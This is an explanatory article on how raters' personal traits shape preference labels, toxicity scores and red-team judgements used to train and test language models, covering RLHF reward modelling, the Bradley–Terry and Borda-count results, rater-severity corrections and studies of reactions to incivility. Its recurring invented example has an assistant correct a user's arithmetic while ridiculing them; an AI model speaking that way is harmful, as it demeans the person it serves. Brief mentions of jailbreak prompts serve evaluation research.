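# How differences between human raters affect preference labels and red-team judgements of AI outputs

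## Raters, their labels and the traits in which they differ

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, depend on people called raters or annotators to judge what the models write. Raters compare answers and score them for rudeness or danger, often through crowdsourcing platforms that pay per task. Developers use the resulting labels to train the next version of a model and to decide whether a model passes a safety test.

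Raters disagree for many reasons. One may have misread the instructions. Another may dread arguments, while a colleague scoring the same text enjoys them. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and political science have studied how much such personal differences affect the labels, and therefore the models trained on them. Much of the evidence concerns what people wrote or said to each other, so it may not apply to AI outputs.

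### One answer, three tasks

In an invented example, a user works out that a price rise from 80 to 100 dollars is 20 per cent and asks an assistant to check. The assistant replies that the rise is 25 per cent, because you divide the extra 20 dollars by the starting price of 80. It adds that a ten-year-old would have known this and that the user should leave numbers to other people. The assistant's arithmetic is right, but its added remarks are uncivil. Incivility is speech that breaks norms of politeness and strikes people as inappropriate, such as insult or ridicule.

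In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees this answer beside another one to the same question. Suppose the other is courteous and gives the same 25 per cent after three paragraphs of reassurance. The rater picks the better answer, and the choice is recorded as a preference label, without the reason for it. A rater who wants the number quickly and doesn't mind the insult may well choose the insulting answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of why raters disagree on pairs like this, lists response style among the causes, meaning cases where the choice depends more on the rater's taste than on the content.

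In a toxicity task, the rater reads one text, without comparing it with another, and scores it or ticks a box. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, survey why raters of online comments disagree. They adopt a common definition of toxic comments as those that are "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". The percentage answer is toxic by that definition, even though its sum is correct.

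Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs try to provoke a model into producing output it shouldn't. A rater then decides whether the output is harmful, and perhaps how harmful. If the rater judges it harmful, the attempt counts as a successful attack and raises the attack success rate, the share of attempts whose outputs raters judge harmful. Suppose a tester goads an assistant for ten messages until it insults the user. Whether the insult counts as harmful depends on the testers' rules, or on the rater if the rules don't cover insults.

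The same rater could prefer this answer in the comparison, give it a high toxicity score and judge it harmless in the red-team test, without contradicting herself.

### How a preference label trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widespread method for turning comparisons into behaviour. A language model generates candidate answers, and raters choose between them in pairs. Their choices train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula that links scores to choices:

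$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$$

Here x is the user's question, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the raters' choices.

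The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the raters, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model accordingly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this step as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of the others. Some developers use a fixed set of comparisons, while others keep collecting new ones as the model changes. If raters mostly rejected the jibe about the ten-year-old, jibes get low scores and the model produces fewer of them, but if raters mostly accepted it for the sake of a quick answer, the model may keep producing them.

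So the labels affect the style of a model's outputs as well as their content. An appendix to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that people underrate the method because they dismiss its effects as "just style".

The formula has no term for the rater. The score depends only on the question and the answer, so a choice made by someone who hates quarrels counts the same as one made by someone who enjoys them.

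### Noticing, minding and judging harmful

"Is this rude?", "Does it bother me?" and "Is it harmful?" are different questions, and rating tasks often run them together.

A rater can recognise rudeness by comparing the text with conventions she knows, much as she recognises a grammatical mistake, and she can do this without feeling anything. Whether the text bothers her is a fact about herself, so nobody else can correct her on it. When she judges that a text is harmful, she is predicting or reporting its effect on someone, who may be the user, a third party or a reader she has never met.

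Rudeness, upset and harm don't always occur together. Old friends trade insults that are plainly rude, but nobody minds or comes to harm. A courteous, well-organised recipe for a nerve agent is polite, but people would mind it and it could do harm. A frank account of an operation may upset a squeamish reader although it is polite and useful. Almost everyone would agree that the percentage answer is rude, but whether it bothers raters varies from one to another, and whether it does harm depends partly on who asked. A confident accountant may laugh at a remark that makes a struggling pupil give up.

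The toxicity definition above mixes these. "Rude" and "disrespectful" are about norms, while "likely to make someone leave" is a prediction about another person's reaction. It is unclear how a rater should label a comment if she would stay in the discussion herself but thinks others would leave. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which developers want the probability that an average reader would find a comment toxic but get the probability that a particular rater, with limited time and attention, finds it toxic.

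Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked a better-defined question about harm in *PluriHarms*. They had people rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100, imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate response. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked the top. Raters used their own values and judgement to place everything in between.

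The scale defines its two ends and deliberately leaves the middle open. Tone plays almost no part in the ratings, because raters see a request and no output. The two anchors differ in what the assistant would be helping someone to do, not in how it speaks to the user, so the scale has no obvious place for a response that gives a correct sum but insults the user.

A pairwise comparison leaves even more to the judgement of each rater, who decides how much politeness, pleasantness, safety, correctness and brevity count towards "better".

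A trait may affect a rater's answers to one of these questions but not the others. For example, a person who avoids conflict might see as much rudeness as anyone else but mind it more. Her scores would then differ from other raters' on "does it bother me" but match theirs on "is it rude". If a task blended the two questions, researchers couldn't tell from her scores whether she saw more rudeness or minded it more.

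### The traits and how researchers measure them

Conflict orientation is how comfortable a person is with open conflict. People who are at ease with it are called conflict-approaching, and people who avoid it are called conflict-avoidant. In *Orientations toward Conflict and the Conditional Effects of Political Disagreement*, Testa, Hibbing and Ritchie (2014) argue that positive and negative orientations are two separate dimensions rather than ends of a single scale, because a person can find arguments both enjoyable and unpleasant, or neither.

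Their questionnaire has six true-or-false items. Three give reasons for being reluctant to talk about politics, such as "Because I don't like arguments" and "Because it creates enemies". The other three give reasons for joining in, such as "Because it is enjoyable or entertaining". Each respondent gets a score from 0 to 3 for each set. Other researchers use the 75-item Conflict Communication Scale and reduce the answers to one score, from avoidant to approaching. With a single score, someone who both loves and dreads a quarrel can land in the middle, next to someone who does not care.

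With only six items, the scale is an imprecise measure. Cronbach's alpha is the usual index of a scale's internal consistency, and researchers commonly want 0.7 or more. In the student sample of Testa and colleagues, it was 0.48 for the negative items and 0.57 for the positive ones. They argue that alpha is only a lower bound on reliability and that their statistical tests support the two-dimensional structure. All six items are also about political talk, so using them to predict how someone reacts to an insult over percentages assumes that a taste for political argument reflects a taste for conflict in general.

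Temperament covers a person's lasting emotional and social dispositions. Psychologists mostly measure it with questionnaires on the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate how well short statements describe them. Agreeableness is the tendency to be warm and trusting and to keep the peace. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, anger or hurt, and its opposite is emotional stability. One would expect these two traits to matter most when an assistant is rude.

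Agreeableness and emotional stability also overlap with conflict orientation. Testa and colleagues report that conflict-averse people tend to be more agreeable and less emotionally stable, so a study that measures only one of these traits may be detecting the effect of another. *PluriHarms* measures none of them. The Mini-IPIP is a very short Big Five questionnaire, and Li and colleagues used only its four items on intellect and imagination, which belong to openness.

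They did measure empathy, with a 16-item version of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. It has four parts:

- empathic concern, which is feeling for people in trouble
- perspective taking, which is seeing a matter from another's side
- fantasy, which is entering into the lives of fictional characters
- personal distress, which is one's own unease when others are in difficulty

It makes sense to separate empathic concern from personal distress, because the first could make a rater think about the insulted user, while the second could make her want to stop reading.

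According to moral foundations theory, people differ in which considerations they treat as moral. The 20-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire gives a score for each of five considerations: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. A crude joke about a religious rite might trouble a rater who scores high on purity, while another rater sees nothing wrong with it. Li and colleagues added a ten-item survey of life-guiding values such as power and benevolence, and placed people on a political scale from very conservative to very liberal.

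Past experience of online abuse is a history, whereas the other traits are dispositions. Researchers ask people how much of it they have had and code the answers from low to high. The effect could go in either direction, because someone with years of such experience may recognise abuse sooner than others or may have stopped reacting to it.

Every one of these measures is a self-report, so each records how people see themselves, or wish to appear, along with how they are.

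### Why demographic categories are only a partial stand-in

Age, gender and ethnicity are quicker to collect than any personality score, and crowdsourcing platforms make them easy to use. Zhang and colleagues note that clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk can pay extra to select raters by age, income or stock ownership. They add that no list of such characteristics could be complete, and that clients often do not know which ones their task requires.

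A rater's social category can give some information about their traits. If one group is harassed online more than another, a rater from that group is more likely to have experienced harassment. But two women of the same age, town and education may interpret the same quarrel in opposite ways, and Zhang and colleagues list personal preferences that follow no social category as a separate source of disagreement. Coding also makes the categories cruder. Li and colleagues, for example, reduced ethnicity to white or other for their statistics because most of their raters were white. Some raters also misstate who they are, for instance by registering as American to get better-paid tasks.

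Even when two groups of raters really differ, the cause is still uncertain. It might be temperament, experience, or one group knowing a dialect that the other does not.

### Reasons for disagreement that are not traits

Two raters with the same temperament can still label the same answer differently, and the most common cause is probably the instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that some clients list the permitted labels without explaining them. One rater may then take "harmful" to include insults, while another takes it to mean only dangerous information. When raters compare two answers, they may also disagree because the user's request is vague and each answer fits a sensible reading of it. *Diverging Preferences* describes raters disagreeing over whether a model should have refused a request, and over which of two refusals is better.

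Raters can mislabel an item because they lack knowledge or because the item leaves out information they need. A rater who also believes that the rise is 20 per cent will mark the assistant as wrong as well as rude. Slang, new coinages, deliberate misspellings and switches between languages produce similar errors. If the user asked for a tutor in the style of a drill sergeant but the rater sees only the final answer, even a competent rater has to guess at the context, and another may guess differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls an item impossible when it does not contain enough information to settle the label. It suggests reworking the data or filtering it, and choosing better raters would not help.

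Inattention produces its own patterns of error. Zhang and colleagues describe raters who scan for curse words to save time. The percentage answer contains none, so such a rater would not flag it. A hurried reader can also miss a single vicious sentence in a long text. To screen out careless raters, Li and colleagues included three items that told participants to give a rating within a certain range, and they dropped anyone who missed one. This kind of check catches people who are not reading, but it is less good at catching people who skim. It also cannot distinguish raters who rely on curse words out of haste from those who sincerely think those words are toxic wherever they occur.

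Labels also differ by chance, as when a rater misclicks or would score a borderline text differently the next day. A label with no opinion behind it is close to chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the term "non-attitude" for cases where a rater has no preference and chooses only because the task requires a choice. It distinguishes this from a measurement artefact, where the method of asking produces the answer, and from a genuine preference, which may be weakly formed and still deserve a place in the training data. One sign of a non-attitude is that the rater's answer changes when the same question is repeated.

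The causes of disagreement between raters are hard to separate in practice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) notes that a split in preference labels may reflect different opinions, low confidence or careless work, so it records how raters read the answers as well as which one they pick. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in principle, one could give raters more time, context and expertise, see which disagreements shrink, and treat those that remain as differences of view. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, which can interact. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only from systematic variation.

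The effect of a stable trait would be systematic in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether it belongs in the data. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal, and disagreement from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes as noise. Zhang and colleagues are less sure that every personal influence belongs in the data. They give the example of a sports fan who finds an insult toxic when it is aimed at his own team but acceptable when it is aimed at the opponents.

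Whether a low score is an error seems to depend on what the label is for. An easily offended rater's low score for the percentage answer is the information developers need if they want to know how people feel when an assistant sneers at them, but it may be a mistake if they want to know whether the answer broke a written rule against harassment.

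## How a difference between raters enters a label

A simple model splits a rater's score for an answer into four parts: the quality of the answer, the severity of the rater, an interaction between the rater's traits and the answer's content, and noise. For hostile content the model looks like this:

$$\text{score} = q - s - w \times h + e$$

In this formula, q is the answer's quality apart from its tone, and s is the rater's severity, the amount by which she marks everything down. The answer's hostility is h, and this rater gives it a weight of w. The last term, e, is noise, such as misclicks and passing moods.

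A rater with a high w marks down insulting answers but not courteous ones. If every rater had the same w, the penalty for insults would be part of the answer's quality, so only differences in w produce a trait-by-content interaction.

In a variant of the percentage example, the blunt answer gives the exact figure along with an insult, while the polite answer gives only a rough figure. The blunt answer has quality 6 and hostility 1, and the polite answer has quality 5 and hostility 0. The table shows how four invented raters would score them, leaving out noise.

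| Rater | Severity (s) | Weight on hostility (w) | Polite answer | Blunt answer | Blunt minus polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Dan | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Ben scores both answers two points lower than Ana does. If a developer averages scores, a model will look worse when people like Ben rate it. But when Ben compares the two answers, his strictness applies to both and cancels out, so he agrees with Ana that the blunt one is better by a point. Cleo's dislike of insults doesn't cancel out, because only one answer contains an insult.

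Ben and Cleo give the blunt answer the same score for different reasons, and you can't tell from the score which of them minded the insult. This is a problem for red-team judgements, where a rater usually sees only one output. If any score below 3 counts as a failure, only Dan fails the blunt answer, and half of the points he takes off come from strictness he would apply to any answer.

A rater's severity cancels out only if the rater is equally strict with everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of raters, calls this assumption unrealistic where raters are biased towards some of the people or works they judge. It also criticises the assumption that a rater's severity stays the same as they score more items.

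### Estimating severity from real scores

Educational testers have long had to correct for harsh examiners, and one of their main tools is the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. The model predicts the odds that a rater gives a certain score rather than the one below it:

$$\log\left(\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}\right) = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

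θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the question, and ρ is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to get this rater to move up to score k. Thresholds also show centrality, a rater's preference for the middle of the scale. A rater who never gives a 1 or a 7 makes good and bad models look more alike.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the statistical model to scores that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had judged the output of 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point scales. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. On raw averages, the language model T5 ranked first among the AI systems. After the correction for rater severity, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people, partly because severe raters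 had scored one of those two models.

This is weak evidence about the summarisers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept, and they had to fit each source separately because they could not estimate a joint model, which makes the corrected ranking less secure. The study does show that rater severity can be large enough to matter when people score AI outputs. The correction also requires groups of raters to score some of the same outputs, because otherwise nobody can tell a harsh group from one that received bad outputs.

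The word "severity" can mean opposite things in different studies. On a quality scale, a severe rater gives low marks. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies the same kind of model to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled for hate speech. There, a severe rater is *less* likely to call a comment hateful, because she sets a higher bar for hatefulness.

Sachdeva and Boudol also add interaction terms to test whether the strictness of a language model acting as a rater changes with the survey question or with the group a comment targets. The same terms could show whether conflict-avoidant people are stricter only with hostile text.

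The noise term can also distort a label, because noise does not always average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues) compares raters in the *PluriHarms* data who scored similar requests consistently with those who did not. The less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on the 100-point scale. Adding more raters of the same kind would not remove that gap.

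They add that raters who interpret a word such as "helpful" differently can each be perfectly consistent. In the scores, this difference would look just like a trait-by-content interaction. A developer would need to rewrite the question to remove a difference in interpretation, whereas a difference in taste would remain however clear the question was.

### The Bradley–Terry model

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains where the model comes from. Each answer has an underlying reward, which the rater perceives with some random error, and she picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of each choice is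 a logistic function of the difference in rewards.

In this model, only differences in reward affect the predicted choices. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a question would leave them unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of value. A rater's severity cancels out of the comparisons for the same reason.

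Raters still differ in how much weight they give hostility. Suppose a blunt answer is 1 point better than a polite one on accuracy but 1 point worse on hostility. Suppose also that conflict-avoidant raters give hostility a weight of 2, and conflict-approaching raters give it a weight of 0.

For an avoidant rater, the blunt answer's reward is 1 − 2 = −1 relative to the polite one, so she chooses it with probability 0.27. For an approaching rater the difference is +1 and the probability is 0.73. Now suppose that 70 per cent of the pool is avoidant. The share of choices that go to the blunt answer is

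$$0.7 \times 0.27 + 0.3 \times 0.73 \approx 0.41$$

A reward model gives each answer a single score for all raters, so it fits this 0.41 share with a score difference of the logarithm of 0.41/0.59, or about −0.37. If only 30 per cent of the pool is avoidant, the share is 0.59 and the learned difference is about +0.37. The answers and each group's tastes are the same in both cases, so the change comes only from the mix of raters.

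Each rater in the example prefers one of the answers by a full point, but the reward model learns a mild preference that none of them holds.

A mild preference can have a large effect on the trained model. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose the untrained model gives the blunt and the polite answer equally often. With β at 5, the trained model gives the blunt answer about 13 per cent of the time with the mostly avoidant pool and about 87 per cent of the time with the mostly approaching pool.

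One common extension gives each rater her own noise level. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions that multiply the reward difference by a reliability factor for each rater, so that erratic raters count for less. This helps when raters are careless, but it works badly when they differ in taste. If most raters avoid blunt answers, a rater who always picks the blunt answer will keep contradicting the shared ranking, and the method would probably treat her as unreliable even though she is consistent.

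### When a minority minds much more

In the first example, both groups feel equally strongly. In a second invented example, they don't, and for simplicity there is no noise, so everyone always picks the answer they value more. The polite answer is worth 0 to everyone. The blunt answer is worth +1 to 60 per cent of raters and −4 to the other 40 per cent.

The blunt answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. Its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, which is lower than the polite answer's. If the minority had disliked it only slightly, at −0.1, the raters would have made the same choices, but its average value would have been +0.56.

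Noise in raters' choices preserves a little of the missing information, because people who feel strongly choose more consistently. If these raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, the blunt answer would win only about 45 per cent of comparisons and get the lower reward. But a rater at −4 already rejects the blunt answer 98 times in 100, so a rater at −40 can hardly reject it more often. Multiplying the minority's distress by ten would move the learned reward difference only from −0.22 to −0.25.

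More data of the same kind would not solve this. Halpern and colleagues show that, with a curved function such as the logistic, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in which answer is better on average, even for a single question with two answers.

Recording how long each choice takes might help, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when their preference is stronger. They prove that choices and times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

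Their proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious before deciding. That may not hold for the traits at issue here, since an anxious rater might take longer over everything. They tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices between payments due at different times. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

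Developers can also ask each rater more questions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal hidden types of rater and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Halpern and colleagues report that, for simpler models, two comparisons from the same person can be enough. In either case, the developer needs more information than a single anonymous choice contains.

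### Learned rewards follow the Borda count

With more than two answers, the learned ranking does not have to follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule it follows. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or temperament.

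They prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer from the set:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a, b)$$

A is the set of answers, |A| is the number of answers, and p(a, b) is the share of raters who choose a over b. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so an answer that wins more often must get a higher reward.

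Suppose a third answer to the percentage question is polite but rambling. Sixty per cent of raters rank the blunt answer first, the polite one second and the rambling one last. The other 40 per cent rank the polite answer first, the rambling one second and the blunt one last.

- The blunt answer beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so it averages 60 per cent.
- The polite answer beats the blunt one 40 per cent of the time and the rambling one always, so it averages 70 per cent.
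- The rambling answer averages 20 per cent.

The polite answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the blunt one. Including the rambling answer changes the result, because the minority rank even that above the blunt answer, which they find insulting. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda count to favour answers that most people can accept over answers that divide them. Critics object that the rule rewards bland answers.

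The ranking therefore depends on which answers the developer included, and even adding near-copies of an existing answer can change the rewards. It also depends on how the developer handles disagreement before training. If the developer keeps only the majority label for each pair, answers rank by how many others they beat by majority vote, and the blunt answer comes first again.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons and has to generalise from them, so the score for one answer affects the scores for others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can even rank one answer above another when every rater prefers the second. The Borda count is therefore best understood as the target of training, rather than a prediction of what a given reward model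 will do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that this ranking agrees with the ranking by average value if the raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. A trait-by-content interaction means the distribution is not the same for every answer, because raters differ more over a hostile answer than over a courteous one. The researchers also prove that in general no method can recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

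They also show that the Borda count averages an answer's percentile across raters. An answer that a rater finds unbearable counts only as the worst in her list, no matter how much worse it is than the others. This can harm a minority with a serious need. In their example, most users of a college advice chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. But they point out that giving full weight to extreme feelings could be dangerous, since a few fanatics could then outweigh everyone else.

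### Reward models that output a distribution

An ordinary reward model gives an answer one score, even if raters are split over it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores with a probability for each. In one version the range is a normal curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. The predicted chance that answer a beats answer b is then

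$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns its input into a probability, much as the logistic function does. A second version divides the scale into steps and learns a probability for each step. Later work has generalised the idea, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a probabilistic reward model.

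A wide spread is a sign that something outside the text affects the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure this with r², the share of the variation in value that the text explains. They tested it on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The models' input did not show which instruction applied to each pair. With the normal-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but 0.53 for the two together.

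Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data did so for 25 per cent of the prompts. The stepped version did so for 32 per cent when they ranked answers by average score, but for only 13 per cent when they ranked them by the bottom end of each range. With the second ranking, accuracy on helpfulness was only two points below that of the ordinary model.

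The hidden context in this experiment was a difference in instructions, which is probably larger and cleaner than a difference in temperament. The method also doesn't identify who disagrees or why. A wide spread for the blunt answer could come from conflict-avoidant raters, careless raters or an unclear question.

It also does not fully recover how strongly people feel. If the blunt answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons with the polite one, the formula fits equally well with a mean difference of 0.25 and a combined spread of 1, or with a difference of 2.5 and a spread of 10. Comparisons with other answers can narrow the range of values that fit, but Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the learned distribution is accurate.

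### What the evidence has to supply

The worked examples use convenient numbers, and the conclusions depend heavily on them. If avoidant raters gave hostility a weight of 1.2 and approaching raters a weight of 0.8, instead of 2 and 0, the pool with 70 per cent avoidant raters would produce a learned difference of −0.08 instead of −0.37. To judge how much temperament matters in practice, one would need to know:

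- how much raters differ in the weight they give to hostility in AI outputs, and how much of that difference traits such as conflict orientation explain
- how much they differ in plain severity, which affects absolute scores but mostly cancels in comparisons
- what mix of people real rater pools contain
- how strongly people on each side feel, since their choices reveal little about it
- how often the same rater gives the same answer twice, which separates a lasting difference from noise
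- how often the answers in a real comparison differ in hostility at all, because otherwise the weight on hostility has nothing to act on.

If a study shows people only hostile texts, researchers can't distinguish a dislike of hostility from general strictness. Conflict-avoidant people might score those texts more harshly for either reason, and researchers would need their scores for harmless texts to tell which.

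## Experiments on how people react to rude and hostile speech

Sydnor (2019) argues in *Disrespectful Democracy* that people's conflict orientation shapes how they respond to incivility in political media. Her experiments used both civil and uncivil material, so they can help separate a dislike of hostility from general strictness.

### Conflict orientation and feelings about rudeness

In an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers, Sydnor describes two experiments. In the first, in 2014, a non-representative sample of 600 people each watched a clip of cable news hosts talking with guests. Some saw a civil conversation, and others saw one with interruptions, shouting and finger-pointing. The second, in 2016, used a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people and clips from a congressional hearing and the cooking competition *MasterChef*.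 Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how much anxiety, disgust, anger, enthusiasm and amusement the clip had made them feel.

People who avoid conflict reported more disgust, anger and anxiety than people who enjoy it. People who enjoy conflict reported more positive emotions than others when they watched an uncivil clip. Both the cooking clips and the political clips produced this pattern, and it didn't seem to depend on whether the viewer was a Democrat or a Republican.

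In her wider research, which included six surveys and survey experiments, conflict-avoidant people were no more or less likely than others to see a media message as uncivil. But they were put off by rudeness that conflict-approaching people enjoyed.

The difference in feelings is the more certain of these two results, because a study that finds no difference may have missed a small one. Sydnor's article does not give the size of the emotional differences, so we can't use it to estimate w, the weight a rater gives to hostility. She assigned the clips at random but could not assign conflict orientation, so a related trait such as agreeableness could account for some of the extra disgust.

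### From feelings to labels

Sydnor's participants reported feelings and did not label AI outputs, so any consequence for AI training is an inference.

Both groups recognised rudeness equally often, so conflict orientation should have little effect on toxicity scores based on how rude a text is. It should have more effect if raters judge toxicity by whether they would leave the conversation.

Disgust or amusement can affect a preference label more directly, so a conflict-avoidant rater should choose the polite answer more often than a conflict-approaching one. In the simple model of a score, the two raters would agree on how hostile an answer is (h) but differ in w.

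This could mislead a developer who screens raters by having them score texts for rudeness. The raters may agree almost perfectly, and the developer may conclude that it doesn't matter which of them compares answers. But the preference labels would still depend on how many of them mind the rudeness.

However, strong feelings don't always change what people do. Participants in the 2016 experiment said whether they would share the clip on social media before they reported their emotions, and Sydnor found no clear pattern in who would share it. Picking the better of two answers seems closer than sharing a video to reporting how much you like something, but her experiments did not test such choices.

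People who enjoy conflict probably react to rudeness too. In a large American survey experiment on partisan television, incivility from a programme on the viewers' own side made them feel less close to their party and trust it less. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who enjoy conflict. So the earlier worked example, in which conflict-approaching raters gave hostility no weight, probably exaggerates the gap between the groups.

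Sydnor also let participants write a comment to post with the clip. Those who like conflict offered a relevant opinion about 40 per cent of the time after a political clip, whether it was civil or not, while those who dislike conflict did so 10 per cent of the time after an uncivil one. If chatbot users behave the same way, a developer who relies on voluntary comments will hear too much from people who like conflict, even if the paid raters are a balanced group.

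### Traits that go with seeing less incivility

Some other traits do seem to affect how much incivility people see. Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2025), in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, surveyed 1,884 Americans in February 2024. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description at once so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect.

Respondents saw two invented election candidates side by side, each with four tweets. Each candidate's last tweet attacked their opponents, either with insults such as "Idiots, the lot of them! #Morons" or with ridicule such as sarcastic praise for "superior thinkers". Respondents rated how impolite each attack was from 0 to 100, and how unacceptable, abnormal and wrong it was. Vargiu and colleagues combined the answers into one incivility score, giving impoliteness half the weight. The average score was 56, with a standard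 deviation of 23.

The researchers predicted that people would see less incivility where rudeness was normal or expected, but none of their predictions came true. Respondents rated attacks by candidates who said they valued strength over kindness 4.24 points more uncivil than attacks by candidates who put empathy first. They rated attacks in a race already full of insults 3.56 points more uncivil than attacks in a civil race. The candidate's gender and outsider status had no significant effect, nor did the choice of a moral or non-moral issue or a statement that the attack was a response to earlier attacks. But respondents rated attacks by candidates from their own party 2.68 points less uncivil than attacks by candidates whose party was not disclosed, and attacks by candidates from the other party 3.93 points more uncivil.

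Vargiu and colleagues suggest that the talk of strength and insults may have primed respondents to notice rudeness. If so, item order could matter in a red-team test, because a rater who has just read several hostile outputs might mark the next one more harshly. This is speculative, and a long series could also dull the rater's reaction.

They then compared people with different traits. Three of these traits make up the "Dark Triad" of personality: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a liking for cunning and schemes) and psychopathy (coldness and antisocial tendencies). Another, authoritarian aggression, is the belief that hurting people is justified if an authority approves or if it protects an authority. The last column of the table below multiplies each coefficient by the trait's standard deviation, to show the difference between an average person and someone moderately high on the trait.

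| Trait | Change in incivility score per point on the trait's scale | Change per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian aggression | −1.86 | −2.4 |
| Narcissism | −1.07 | −1.5 |
| Populist attitudes | −0.72 | −0.7 |
| Trait aggressiveness | −0.63 | −0.7 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.58 | −0.8 |
| Felt social marginalisation | −0.45 | about −1.2 |
| Psychopathy | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.2 |

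All these differences are small. The largest is about a tenth of the standard deviation of the incivility scores and is smaller than the 6.6-point gap between an attack from the other party and one from the respondent's own party.

The trait results are also correlational and exploratory, as Vargiu and colleagues emphasise. They estimated each trait in a separate statistical model, so overlapping traits may reflect the same difference between people, and adding their coefficients together would be wrong. The models also count every rated profile as an observation, although each respondent rated several. Traits differ only between respondents, so there is less evidence about them than the number of ratings suggests.

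Every rated tweet contained an insult or ridicule, so the overall coefficients can't show whether authoritarian respondents were lenient about hostility or about everything. General leniency can't explain the results for psychopathy, however. People who scored higher on it saw more incivility than others in ridicule but less in insults, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the combined result. These opposite effects look like a trait-by-content interaction, but nobody had predicted it and it needs to be replicated.

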